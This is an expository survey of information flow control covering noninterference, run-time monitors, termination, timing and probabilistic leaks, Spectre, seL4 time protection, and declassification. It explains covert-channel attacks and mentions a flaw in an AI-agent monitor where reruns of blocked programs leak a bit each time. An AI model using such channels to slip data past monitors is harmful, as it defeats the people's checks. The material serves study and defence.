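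The rule also stops harmless programs. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, give an example in which x is high and y starts as true:

```
if x then y := false
y := true
```

The result is always true, but the monitor stops the program whenever x is true. Their alternative, permissive upgrade, lets the first assignment happen and marks y as "partially leaked", meaning that other runs might have left it with a low label. The program can remove the mark by overwriting y, but the monitor stops it if it branches on y before then. They prove that every run that finishes under no-sensitive-upgrade also finishes under this rule.

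A programmer can avoid many of the remaining stops by explicitly raising a variable to high before the program branches on it, so that its label is the same in every run. Austin and Flanagan propose automatically finding where this is needed. A website would first release an instrumented version that records these places and never stops, but gives no security guarantee. Once few new places turn up, the site would release the corrected program with the full checks.

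Two other approaches deal with the untaken branch directly. A hybrid monitor reads the code of the skipped branch and raises the label of every variable that branch would have assigned. Secure multi-execution, described in *To Secure a Flow* (Ahmadian, 2025), runs one copy of the program for each label. The low copy receives default values (0 in the table) in place of secrets, and only its outputs reach low observers.

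| Method | If secret = 0 | If secret = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple monitor | `public` is 0, with a low label | `public` is 1, with a low label |
| No-sensitive-upgrade | `public` is 0, with a low label | Stops at "temp := 1" |
| Permissive upgrade | `public` is 0, with a low label | Stops at "if temp ≠ 1" |
| Hybrid monitor | `public` is 0, with a high label | `public` is 1, with a high label |
| Secure multi-execution | Low observers receive 0 | Low observers receive 0 |

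Secure multi-execution runs a separate copy of a program for each security level. This guarantees noninterference for any program, because the low-security copy never has the secret. If a program was already secure, its terminating runs behave as before. The drawback is the extra computation needed to run several copies.

### Precision, generated code and label creep

Type systems reject some secure programs because they ignore the values of variables. The program "if h then l := 1 else l := 1" reveals nothing about h, but the type system above rejects it when h is high and l is low. Giving each variable a fixed label causes further rejections. Ahmadian gives the example of a program that uses one temporary variable to swap two secrets and then two public values. The compiler rejects this program whichever label the variable has. To avoid this problem, Sebastian Hunt and David Sands designed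 a flow-sensitive type system, in which a variable's label may change from one line to the next.

A monitor avoids some of these rejections because it checks only what happens during a run. For example, it would let the program with the impossible assignment run, since the assignment from z to y never occurs. Russo and Sabelfeld report that, when labels are fixed, a sound monitor accepts the runs of every program that the type system accepts, and some runs of programs that the type system rejects.

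When labels are fixed, dynamic monitors can accept more programs than static type systems. Russo and Sabelfeld prove that purely dynamic monitors, which examine neither later instructions nor the branches a program skips, lose this advantage when labels may change. Any sound monitor of this kind will stop or alter some program that Hunt and Sands's type system accepts. Hybrid monitors do examine skipped branches, so the result does not apply to them, and Russo and Sabelfeld construct some that accept more programs than the type system does.

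The two methods also catch problems at different times. A compiler reports a problem to the programmer before release, whereas a monitor may stop the program while it is being run by a user who can do nothing about it.

Monitors have a clear advantage when a program generates some of its code as it runs. A JavaScript program, for example, can build a string and execute it as code, which a compiler cannot check in advance. Kozyri and colleagues observe that designers usually build flow control into the compiler for strongly typed languages, and use run-time or hybrid methods for languages such as JavaScript. AI agents that write and run their own code pose the same problem as JavaScript, which is why *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) attaches labels at run time.

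Labels drift upward under Denning's joins, a problem researchers call label creep. Every method that propagates labels has this problem to some degree, but it is worst when a single label covers a whole process. After reading one secret, the process can no longer write anything public, and a long-running process tends to end up in that state. Labeling individual variables and lowering the program-counter label at the end of a branch both slow label creep, but neither prevents it.

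In *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) measured label creep by running 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems, such as letting an attacker inject commands or sending private data to a website. In most of them, the amount of data labeled sensitive grew steadily during the run. Tracking implicit flows as well as explicit ones increased label creep by more than 40% and required tracking 2.5 times as many operations.

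Tracking explicit flows alone was enough to detect most of the problems. Detecting a few programs that spied on users also required tracking the branches that each program took. Tracking skipped branches revealed no further problems, and only five programs contained flows through them.

These results come mostly from programs with accidental flaws. The sample was chosen for its known flaws, and Staicu and colleagues do not present it as representative. An attacker who knows that a monitor ignores skipped branches can write the three-line leak above on purpose. So the simpler analysis suits a company looking for bugs in its own code much better than it suits anyone running code from a stranger, or code that an AI model wrote after reading a stranger's web page.

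### Languages and libraries

Jif, the best-known static system, extends Java with labels. It grew out of Andrew Myers's doctoral work at MIT, *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control* (Myers, 1999). The compiler does most of the checking and leaves the rest to run time. FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner do similar checks on Caml and Ada programs, respectively.

JSFlow is a JavaScript interpreter that labels individual values and follows the no-sensitive-upgrade rule. LIO is a Haskell library that labels the whole computation. The computation's current label rises as the program reads more sensitive data, and the program may then write only at that label or above, much as under Biba's low-water mark policy. In *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014) extend LIO so that the labels on stored data can change as well. They warn that the obvious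 way to do this opens a fast covert channel through the labels themselves, and they give a safe version.

Few programmers outside research use information flow control. Staicu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that tools covering both explicit and implicit flows were little used in practice, while taint analysis, which tracks only explicit flows, was widespread. In *Filament*, Ching, Zhou and Zhang (2026) attribute this to the need for special compilers. A company would have to rewrite large systems in a new language, and someone would have to keep that language's compiler up to date with the original compiler.

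Filament avoids this by being an ordinary library for the Rust language. The programmer marks a region that depends on a secret, and the standard Rust compiler then checks assignments there against a program-counter label. An earlier Rust library, Cocoon, confines secrets to marked blocks, and the functions that a block calls may not change any variable visible outside themselves. This restriction is awkward even for a simple game of Battleship, where a function has to record a ship's secret position on a grid that belongs to its caller. The Cocoon version does this with an "unchecked operation", which turns off the protection for that line.

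Ching and colleagues rewrote Cocoon's four sample applications and an email program from the Jif project, removing 12 unchecked operations and deliberate releases that Cocoon had required. Researchers have proved that coarse and fine labelling can in principle express the same programs, so the gain is in convenience. It still affects security, because a reviewer has to examine by hand every line where the checks are off.

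## What the observer can see: termination, timing and probability

Volpano and colleagues' type system ensures that secrets do not affect the final values of low variables in runs that finish. An observer may also see intermediate outputs, notice that an expected output is missing, measure how long a run takes, or count how often each answer occurs. Every noninterference theorem therefore depends on a description of the observer. Nelson and colleagues write it as a function observe(s, u), which gives the values that domain u can see in state s, and their theorem does not rule out leaks through anything this function omits.

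In the examples below, the secret is a four-digit PIN, with all 10,000 values equally likely. Several of the programs satisfy one version of noninterference but still reveal some or all of the PIN to a slightly stronger observer.

### Runs that never finish

The type system's guarantee is termination-insensitive, meaning it compares only runs that finish. It therefore allows a program that loops forever if the PIN is 0 and otherwise sets a public variable to 0. The usual defence was that a program leaks at most one bit this way, because it either finishes or does not.

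Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that this defence fails when a program produces output as it runs. Adapted to the PIN, their example is:

```
for i = 0 to 9999
    output i on a public channel
    if i = pin then loop forever
```

If the PIN is 4071, the program outputs the numbers from 0 to 4071, then enters an endless loop and outputs nothing more. The type system accepts the program because the counting loop and the output use only low data, and the test on the PIN doesn't assign to any variable. Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner also accept programs of this kind. A crash, such as a stack overflow, would leak the PIN just as well as the endless loop.

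The older definition cannot describe this situation, because it ignores every run that does not finish. It would accept a program that prints the PIN and then loops forever. Askarov and colleagues therefore defined security through the observer's knowledge. Let k(o) be the set of PINs that could have produced the outputs o, and let o·v be those outputs followed by one more output v. The observer knows the program and its public inputs. A program is

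- termination-sensitive noninterfering if k(o·v) = k(o), so that a new output reveals nothing;
- termination-insensitive noninterfering if k(o·v) is the union of k(o·v′) over every possible next value v′, so that the observer may learn something from the fact that an output appeared, but nothing from its value.

| Program | Final values of finished runs | Termination-insensitive, with outputs | Termination-sensitive |
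|---|---|---|---|
| Loops forever if the PIN is 0, otherwise outputs 0 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Counts up to the PIN, then loops forever | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Outputs the PIN, then loops forever | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The middle column is the "progress-insensitive" condition that Jif and JSFlow enforce. The counting program satisfies it because, after 0, 1 and 2, the next output can only be 3. When the 3 appears, the observer learns that the PIN is not 2, but only from the fact that the program produced another output.

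Askarov and colleagues also proved that no program satisfying this condition can leak a secret much faster than one that counts through the possible values. In such a deterministic program, only one value can come next at any point, so the observer sees either that value or no further output. After t observations, the possible secrets therefore fall into at most t + 1 groups. Revealing every PIN with certainty takes 10,000 groups and so at least 9,999 observations. A program that prints the PIN digit by digit needs only four outputs, but it violates the condition because several values could come next. Revealing an N-bit secret with certainty takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 observations. If all secrets are equally likely, the observer's chance of guessing correctly after t observations is at most (t + 1)/2ᴺ.

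Long random keys are therefore safe, but short secrets are not. In an experiment with FlowCaml on a 3 GHz machine, a counting program leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds. Askarov and colleagues estimated that leaking a credit card number, with about 50 unknown bits, would take about 18.5 days. Their bound on guessing also assumes that all secrets are equally likely, which is not true of PINs that people choose, so a malicious program could start with the most popular ones.

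Designers keep the weaker condition because enforcing the stronger one would require them to prove that every loop whose condition involves a secret eventually stops, or to ban such loops.

### Running the program again

The observer so far has watched a single run. Birgisson and Sabelfeld, in *Multi-run security*, considered attackers who can run a program repeatedly with inputs of their own, as an analyst does when querying a medical database. Here is one of their examples, with a PIN as the secret and a public number `guess` that the attacker supplies:

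```
while (pin AND guess) ≠ 0 do skip
```

AND compares the two numbers bit by bit. If `guess` is 1, the program hangs exactly when the last bit of the PIN is 1. Setting `guess` to 2, 4, 8 and so on reveals the other bits, and 14 runs are enough, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Each run leaks only one bit, so the program satisfies the termination-insensitive definition. Birgisson and Sabelfeld wrote a similar program, which Jif certified, and used it to extract about one bit per second. At that rate, extracting a credit card number takes less than a minute, compared with 18.5 days by counting.

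They define the attacker's total knowledge as the intersection of what each possible public input would reveal. Requiring that the attacker learn nothing would bring back the termination-sensitive definition. They instead allow one bit in total, however often the attacker runs the program. Their type system enforces this limit by preventing data that is both secret and attacker-controlled from affecting whether a program finishes. In the four-point lattice of secrecy and integrity, a loop condition may not carry the top label (secret, untrusted). The loop above breaks this rule, but "while pin > 5000 do skip" obeys it, and running it again reveals nothing new.

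A run-time monitor that stops a program because of a secret leaks information in the same way. Garby, Gordon and Sands found this weakness in a defence for AI agents (*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, 2026). There, ordinary code outside the monitored part reruns a program after the monitor blocks it, so an attacker can collect one bit per attempt.

### Outputs that differ only in how often they occur

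Suppose a program outputs the last bit of the PIN 99% of the time and the result of a fair coin flip otherwise. Either output can occur with either bit, so low can never rule anything out, and the program passes a possibilistic test. But the output equals the secret bit with probability

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995.

An observer who takes the output at face value is therefore right 99.5% of the time. If the observer can run the program three times with fresh randomness and take the majority answer, the error rate falls below one in 10,000.

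Probabilistic noninterference rules this program out. It requires that, for any two starting states that look alike to low, every low observation has the same probability. A standard measure of how far a program falls short is the statistical distance between the two distributions of observations, μ and ν:

Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|, summed over all observations q.

Here Δ is ½(0.99 + 0.99) = 0.99. An observer who initially thinks the two secrets equally likely can guess correctly with probability at most (1 + Δ)/2, which is again 99.5%.

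Unlike observational determinism, this definition accepts randomness, such as a language model's sampling of words, as long as no secret affects the probabilities. However, a verifier must know how the probabilities depend on the secret, which is difficult when they come from a scheduler or hardware that nobody has modelled precisely.

### Programs that are random and may also hang

Garby and colleagues needed a guarantee that allows for both randomness and endless loops, because they were designing a small programming language for AI agents. They describe a program's results by a subdistribution, a list of probabilities that may add up to less than one. The missing probability is the chance that the program never finishes. (In their language this includes runs that the security checks block.)

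Exact probabilistic noninterference would require two subdistributions to be equal, including the probability that a run never finishes, so it is termination-sensitive. Garby and colleagues tried weakening it by comparing results only among runs that finish, and found that this was the wrong definition. For example, one program flips a coin, loops forever if the coin shows heads and the PIN is odd, and otherwise outputs the coin. The secret affects only whether the program finishes, which a termination-insensitive definition should permit. Yet among finished runs, an odd PIN always gives tails and an even PIN gives tails half the time, so the weakened definition rejects the program.

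They chose a condition called compatibility. Two subdistributions μ and ν are compatible if there is a third, ω, with

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every result q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

The two programs could become identical if they finished more often. For the coin program, ω is the ordinary fair coin. A program satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference if starting states that look alike to a low observer always lead to compatible subdistributions of what that observer sees. This definition reduces to exact probabilistic noninterference when every run finishes, and to the usual termination-insensitive definition when nothing is random.

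The condition also limits how much a program can leak. The smallest possible ω takes the larger of μ(q) and ν(q) for each result, so μ and ν are compatible exactly when these larger values add up to at most one. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference. Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that the two programs never finish. Then

½(1 − d₁) + ½(1 − d₂) + Δ(μ, ν) ≤ 1, and so Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d₁ + d₂)/2.

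The leak is therefore at most the average probability of not finishing. The program that usually outputs the secret bit always finishes, so its bound is zero. Its distance is 0.99, so it violates the condition.

If a program hangs 2% of the time for even PINs and 4% for odd ones, the bound is 3%. One program that reaches this bound flips a fair coin and sometimes hangs instead of reporting the result.

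| | Outputs heads | Outputs tails | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even PIN | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Odd PIN | 46% | 50% | 4% |

The distance is ½(4% + 2%) = 3%. An observer who guesses "even" after heads, "odd" after tails, and at random when the program hangs is right 51.5% of the time. The bound applies to this observer, who learns nothing from a hang. An observer who notices the hang and guesses "odd" is right 52% of the time. In general, the bound on the distance for such an observer is the larger of the two hanging probabilities, 4% here, not their average.

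A small advantage adds up over repeated runs. Someone who could run this program a thousand times would be right more than 95% of the time. The bound is also of little use for programs that usually hang. The counting program never finishes, so its bound is 100%.

Geoffrey Smith and Rafael Alpízar had earlier proposed essentially the same condition for a simple programming language, and had anticipated the bound. To prove that well-typed programs satisfy the condition, they deleted the high parts of a program. Alpízar (2011), in *Secure Information Flow via Stripping and Fast Simulation*, extended the technique to several kinds of language. The stripped program cannot depend on the secret, and it finishes at least as often as the original, so its results can serve as ω. An AI agent may write part of its code while running, so there is no complete program to strip in advance. Garby and colleagues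 instead defined a second way of running the agent, which skips any step as soon as its label turns high and returns a dummy value. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove that every program in their language satisfies the condition.

### Clocks

None of the definitions so far mentions time. Suppose a door lock compares a guess with a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The lock has to reveal whether the whole guess is right, but the time it takes also reveals how many leading digits are right. An attacker can try each value of the first digit until the rejection takes slightly longer, then move on to the second digit. This takes at most 40 guesses, while trying every PIN could take 10,000.

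One thread in a program can also act as a clock for another. Two threads might run side by side under a random scheduler. One executes a loop as many times as the PIN and then sets a public variable to 1. The other counts to 5,000 and sets the same variable to 0. The last write determines the final value, so a large PIN makes 1 more likely. Each thread obeys the rules against explicit and implicit flows. Early type systems for such programs prevented this leak by banning secrets from loop conditions. *A New Type System for Secure Information Flow* (Smith, 2001) calls that restriction severe and proposes a system that also records which data a command's running time depends on. It forbids assignments to public variables after a command whose running time depends on a secret.

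Cryptographers deal with clocks through constant-time programming. The programmer never branches on a secret, never uses a secret to choose a memory address, and avoids instructions whose duration depends on the values they process (division, on many processors). A constant-time PIN check always examines all four digits:

```
d := 0
for i = 1 to 4 do d := d OR (guess[i] XOR pin[i])
accept if d = 0
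```

Here d stays 0 only if every digit matches, and the loop does the same work for every guess. The name is slightly misleading because running time may depend on public data such as the length of a message.

A verifier can check this discipline without measuring time, by adding every branch taken and every memory address used to what low observes and then proving ordinary noninterference. Memory addresses matter because processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so a later read of the same data takes less time. The discipline suits cryptographic code, which is short and has loops of fixed length, but it is much harder to follow in a web browser or a machine-learning system.

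### Hardware that the model leaves out

The Spectre attack, which Paul Kocher and colleagues made public in 2018, showed that this list of observations was still too short. Modern processors do not wait to find out which branch a program will take. They guess, run ahead, and discard the results if the guess was wrong. Consider code that checks whether a position i lies inside an array before using it:

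```
if i < length then y := table[64 * a[i]]
```

The attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid positions, so the processor comes to expect the condition to hold.
2. The attacker supplies a position past the end of the array, where a byte of the secret PIN happens to lie. While the processor waits for `length` to arrive from slow memory, it guesses that the condition holds, reads the secret byte, and loads the part of `table` that the byte selects.
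3. The processor finds that the guess was wrong and discards y. The part of `table` that it loaded stays in the cache.
4. The attacker times a read from each part of `table`. The fast one reveals the byte.

As the program is written, the assignment never runs for an invalid position. A proof that assumes instructions run one after another is still correct, but it describes a machine that differs from the real one. Later definitions of constant-time code therefore also include the steps a processor takes after a wrong guess. Spectre matters for compartments too, because it can turn supposedly trustworthy code into a Trojan horse, according to *Time Protection*, the project page of the Trustworthy Systems research group at UNSW Sydney.

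Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026) describes the general problem using a Trojan program in one compartment and a spy program in another. Their memory is separate, but they take turns on the same processor. The Trojan reads some of its own memory, which pushes the spy's data out of the cache, and the spy then detects that its next reads are slower. Operating systems and their proofs rely on the instruction set, which specifies what each instruction computes but not how long it takes.

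### Time protection in seL4

Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, argued that operating systems must prevent timing channels in the same way that they protect memory. They built a version of the seL4 kernel that does this. It deals with every shared piece of hardware state in one of two ways:

- Partitioning gives each domain its own part. This works for the larger caches, because a kernel can allocate memory so that two domains never use the same cache lines.
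- Flushing resets the state whenever the processor switches domains. This is necessary for the small caches and prediction tables inside each processor core, which a kernel cannot divide. Flushing may take longer when the previous domain has been busy, so the kernel also waits until a fixed time before it starts the next one.

These measures address the two timing channels that Murray and colleagues had left open in seL4. Ge, Yarom and colleagues evaluated the design on x86 and Arm processors, where the hardware limited how well it worked. Sison reports that the tested processors had no instruction for flushing many of the structures inside the core, and that x86 could not flush its smallest cache without flushing all the others. Researchers at ETH Zürich have since designed an instruction for RISC-V, an open processor architecture, that flushes all the state inside a core and then waits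 until a set time.

No finished proof of time protection exists for seL4. The kernel's confidentiality proof still leaves out timing, and the seL4 Foundation writes in *What the Proofs Assume* that such proofs "can never be absolute". Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, proposed extending the proof without modelling time in detail. Hardware makers would promise, in a formal contract, that software can partition or flush all shared state. Verifiers would then prove that the kernel does so at every switch, which is an ordinary claim about its behaviour. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, set out to build such a proof on seL4's existing information-flow proofs.

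The work stopped when its funding ran out and restarted in 2025. It depends on showing that the kernel, while serving one domain, touches only memory addresses that belong to that domain. The team first added a running record of touched addresses to the kernel's specification. This broke many existing proofs, which relied on nothing changing when the kernel reads memory, because each read now changed the record (Sison 2026, *Where are we with Time Protection?*). After some repairs, more than 685 breakages remained. The team now proves instead that references inside the kernel never point outside a fixed set of addresses.

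In September 2026 this proof was still in progress for the abstract specification. The team had yet to complete it for the C code, which accesses addresses that the specification does not include. The existing refinement proof does not fill this gap because it does not cover which addresses the C code reads while computing its results.

One-way communication is even harder to secure. Suppose low writes to a shared region of memory that high may only read. The Bell–LaPadula rules allow this because high is reading down. But high's reads change what is in the cache, and low can detect the change by timing its own accesses, so high can send information to low by reading. The kernel can close this channel by copying the data between separate regions at each switch, at an overhead of about 19–34% per page of memory. The seL4 team is now trying RISC-V hardware that can flush a chosen part of the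 larger cache, but has not yet verified one-way communication.

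## Permitted releases: declassification and endorsement

Most useful software releases some secret information on purpose, and noninterference forbids this as well as unintended leaks through clocks and caches. Suppose a visitor to a login page guesses the PIN 4071. The page accepts the guess if the stored PIN is 4071 and rejects it if the stored PIN is 5000, so the secret affects what a low observer sees. A payroll program that publishes the average salary also violates noninterference, as does a shop that sends out a software key once the customer has paid.

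Declassification deliberately lowers the secrecy level of data, and endorsement deliberately raises its trust level. A system that does either needs a weaker guarantee than noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer rejected the crudest solution, which is to exempt certain programs from the policy. Later definitions are meant to limit what such programs may release.

### Forcing information through an intermediary

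Rushby uses the example of a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Messages arrive in plain text at a component called Red. Red sends the body of each message to Crypto, which encrypts it, and the header to Bypass, which leaves it readable so that network switches can route the message. Black reassembles the two parts and sends them out.

```
          +--> Crypto --+
   Red ---|             |--> Black --> network
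          +--> Bypass --+
```

The policy is Red ⇝ Crypto, Red ⇝ Bypass, Crypto ⇝ Black and Bypass ⇝ Black. Information from Red may reach Black only through Crypto or Bypass. This relation is not transitive, so it does not fit Denning's lattice model.

The purge definition can't express this policy. If Red may not interfere with Black, purging deletes all of Red's actions, and Black must behave as if no message had arrived. If Red may interfere with Black, Red can send it the plaintext directly. Rushby concluded that an intransitive policy makes sense under the purge definition only if each intermediary consists of two isolated halves, one that receives from Red and one that sends to Black. Because the halves are isolated, such a device could not pass messages from Red to Black.

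J. Thomas Haigh and William Young found a better definition in the 1980s. An action by Red should count for Black if an intermediary acts afterwards, and purging should delete it only if none does. In Rushby's notation, sources(α, u) is the set of domains that may influence u, directly or through others, during the sequence α. We compute it from the end of the sequence backwards:

- For the empty sequence, it is {u}.
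- For an action a followed by α, it is sources(α, u), plus dom(a) if dom(a) may interfere with some domain already in that set.

The function ipurge keeps an action exactly when its domain is in the set at that point. The definition of security is the same except that ipurge replaces purge.

Suppose Red submits a message (r₁), Crypto encrypts it (c), and Red submits another (r₂). For Black, the calculation runs as follows.

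| Action, from last to first | May its domain interfere with one in the set? | Set afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₂, by Red | No, the set contains only Black | {Black} | Deleted |
| c, by Crypto | Yes, with Black | {Black, Crypto} | Kept |
| r₁, by Red | Yes, with Crypto | {Black, Crypto, Red} | Kept |

Black's observations may therefore depend on the first message but not on the second, which Crypto has not yet handled. The old purge function would have deleted both messages. The old and new functions give the same result for transitive policies.

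Proving this kind of security requires replacing step consistency with weak step consistency in the unwinding conditions. Suppose Red writes its message into register m, Crypto writes an encrypted copy into register x, and Black reads x. Two states with different messages in m and the same value in x look alike to Black, but after Crypto encrypts the messages, x holds different values, so step consistency fails. Weak step consistency applies only if the two states also look alike to Crypto, the domain that acts. Crypto can see m, so the states look different to it and the condition holds. Local respect is unchanged, and it still fails for a faulty device in which Red can write directly to x.

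Rushby checked the theorem mechanically because earlier attempts had gone wrong. Goguen and Meseguer later recognised that their first proposal for such policies was incorrect, and Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was probably false or of little use.

The policy controls only the route information takes, so a Bypass that forwards message bodies as well as headers satisfies it, and so does a Crypto that encrypts nothing. Rushby treats what these components must do as a separate problem. Roscoe and Goldsmith later criticised the definition with examples of intermediaries that released too much. Von Oheimb replied that the fault lay at least partly in the intermediaries, which Roscoe and Goldsmith had assumed to be wrongly implemented.

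### An observer who knows more than its sources

Ron van der Meyden found a flaw in the definition itself. His 2008 paper, *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, starts from the principle that if L can learn about the outside world only from certain sources, then anything L knows about it should follow from what those sources collectively know.

In the counterexample, H₁ may inform only D₁, H₂ may inform only D₂, and D₁ and D₂ may both inform L. We can think of two government departments, each with its own press officer, and a journalist. Compare two sequences of actions:

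```
h₁ h₂ d₁ d₂        department 1 acts first
h₂ h₁ d₁ d₂        department 2 acts first
```

For L, ipurge keeps all four actions in both cases, because each department acts before its press officer does, and it preserves their order. A system may therefore show L which department acted first and still count as secure. But D₁ sees only h₁ and d₁, and D₂ sees only h₂ and d₂, so the two press officers could not work out that order even by pooling everything they had seen.

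Van der Meyden's repair, called TA-security, calculates how much each domain is allowed to know. Write ta(α, u) for the allowance of domain u after the sequence α. It starts out empty. When a domain v performs an action a, the allowance of u stays the same if v may not interfere with u. Otherwise it becomes

ta(αa, u) = (ta(α, u), ta(α, v), a).

u keeps what it had, learns that a has happened, and receives everything that v was allowed to know at that moment. A system is TA-secure if u sees the same thing after any two sequences that give it the same allowance. In the example, D₁'s allowance contains only the fact that h₁ happened, and D₂'s only the fact that h₂ happened. L's allowance is therefore the same for both sequences, so the system may not show L the order of h₁ and h₂.

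TA-security lets an intermediary pass on things it has not looked at, such as an unopened email attachment. A stricter version, TO-security, lets an intermediary transmit only what it has observed. That suits a censor better, since a censor is supposed to read a document before releasing it. Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* that no algorithm can decide whether a finite-state system is TO-secure. TA-security and Haigh and Young's definition can both be checked in polynomial time.

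The objection is a bigger problem for the definition than for existing proofs. According to van der Meyden (2015), Rushby's unwinding conditions are sound and complete for TA-security, so anyone who has used them to prove a system secure has already ruled out leaks of this kind.

### Four dimensions of release

Routing information through an intermediary is a coarse way to permit releases from a single program that computes an average. Security-typed languages instead provide an expression such as declassify(e, low), which has the same value as e but carries a low label. Without further rules, a program could use it to release any secret. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sorted the many proposed rules by what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A policy that covers only one of these aspects can still miss attacks that exploit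 another.

| Dimension | Example of a policy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What | A purchase log may contain four digits of a card number | Someone may choose different digits for each purchase |
| Who | Only the owner of the data may release it | The owner's program may release too much by mistake |
| Where | Plain text may reach the network only through Bypass | Bypass may let anything through |
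| When | A software key may go out only after payment | Other secrets may go out with the key |

The example in the first row comes from Sabelfeld and Sands. An attacker who controls the choice of digits can collect a full 16-digit card number in four purchases, each of which obeys the policy. Jif is based on the "who" policy, and its labels record the owners of data. The "when" dimension also covers policies based on computing effort, under which an attacker with a realistic amount of time has almost no chance of learning the secret.

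Askarov and Sabelfeld's *Localized Delimited Release* combines the "what" and "where" dimensions of declassification, because defending against such attacks requires covering several dimensions together.

### Delimited release and the salary average

The "what" dimension has the simplest mathematics. Suppose a program may release only whether a secret number is odd or even. We can group all possible secrets by parity and require noninterference within each group, so two secrets with the same parity must lead to the same low results. Ordinary noninterference is the special case in which all secrets belong to one group.

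In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers let the program text define the groups. Every expression inside a declassify statement is an "escape hatch". Delimited release compares pairs of starting memories that agree on everything an observer may see and on the value of every escape hatch open to that observer. A program satisfies it if, for every observer and every such pair, the final memories look the same to the observer whenever the program finishes from both.

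Take a payroll program for three employees with secret salaries h₁, h₂ and h₃:

```
avg := declassify((h₁ + h₂ + h₃) / 3, low)
```

If the salaries are 40, 60 and 80 (in thousands), the average is 60. If the first two employees swap salaries, it is still 60. The two memories agree on the escape hatch, so the definition requires the same public result from both, and the program gives it. Now put two lines in front of the same statement:

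```
h₂ := h₁;  h₃ := h₁
avg := declassify((h₁ + h₂ + h₃) / 3, low)
```

The program now publishes the first employee's salary, which is 40 in one memory and 60 in the other. The escape hatch has the same value, 60, in both starting memories, so the program violates delimited release. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a laundering attack, because it uses a release meant for something else to reveal a secret. A rule that checked only whether the program declassified an average would accept it.

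Laundering can also work one bit at a time. In another of their examples, a shop may learn whether the balance h in an electronic wallet covers a price k. If it does, the program deducts k from h and adds it to a public total l. An attacker can run this code in a loop, with powers of two as prices. For a balance of 13:

| Price k | Is h ≥ k? | Balance h afterwards | Public total l |
|---|---|---|---|
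| 8 | Yes | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | Yes | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | No | 1 | 12 |
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 13 |

The final total equals the original balance. Delimited release rejects the loop because it evaluates the escape hatch h ≥ k only once, in the starting memory, and the result does not determine the balance.

A type system can enforce the definition by rejecting any program that changes an escape hatch's variables before the declassification runs. Both attacks break this rule, while the original average and a single purchase obey it. The rule is stricter than necessary. For example, it rejects a program that replaces h with its parity and then declassifies h, although that program releases less than the policy allows. The definition itself also rejects a program that processes two legitimate purchases in a row, because the answer for the second depends on a balance that the first has changed.

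Delimited release has other limits:

- It can't express a choice, such as a policy that allows the release of h₁ or h₂ but not both.
- It covers one run. A visitor may guess one PIN per login, and the definition does not limit the number of logins.
- It doesn't recognise encryption. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that if f never maps two inputs to the same output, a program may declassify f(h) and then publish h itself. Each group then contains only one secret, so nothing is left to protect. Encryption with a fixed key has this property, so a programmer who declares an encrypted message releasable has also, under this definition, declared the plain text releasable.

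### Attackers who influence the release

Suppose the payroll program publishes the average salary for whichever department a visitor names in a web form. An attacker can name a department with one employee and learn that person's salary. Delimited release accepts this program even though the attacker chooses what is released, because the escape hatch permits releasing the average for the named department.

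In 2001 Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification to rule this out. It requires that an active attacker, who can influence the system, learn no more than a passive one, who only watches. Testing for it takes four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks. If one attack makes the secrets distinguishable, the other must too. The payroll program fails this test. Suppose two salary tables have the same average for the sales department but different pay for the only lawyer. A visitor who asks about sales can't tell the tables apart, but one who asks about the legal department can.

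*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) explains that the four-run test is slightly too strict. For example, a program might take two values from the attacker and use a secret bit to choose which one to publish. An attacker who supplies 0 and 1 learns the bit, while one who supplies 5 and 5 learns nothing. The program fails the test only because the second attack is inept, even though the attacker doesn't control whether the program releases the bit. The paper's definition therefore allows for inept attacks.

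Security-typed languages use integrity labels to enforce robust declassification, which lets a program declassify a value only if no untrusted data has affected either the value or the decision to release it. Biba's integrity rules were separate from the secrecy rules, but once a system allows declassification, protecting its secrets also depends on integrity.

Under this rule, the login page may not declassify its answer until it has endorsed the guess, because the guess comes from an untrusted visitor and affects the answer. Endorsement can also follow policies along the four dimensions. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of trusting data only after checking a digital signature, which is a "when" policy. Until 2017, however, languages that enforced robust declassification did not limit how secret the endorsed data could be.

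### Why endorsement needs a limit too

Cecchetti and colleagues showed what can go wrong with this password checker, which satisfies the earlier rules:

```
check(guess):                      guess is secret and untrusted
    g := endorse(guess)
    result := (g = pin)
    return declassify(result, low)
```

Labelling the guess secret as a precaution lets another part of the program, by mistake or maliciously, pass the stored PIN itself to the function as the guess. That flow is legal because secret and trusted data may always become secret and untrusted. The function then compares the PIN with itself and lets in a visitor who doesn't know it.

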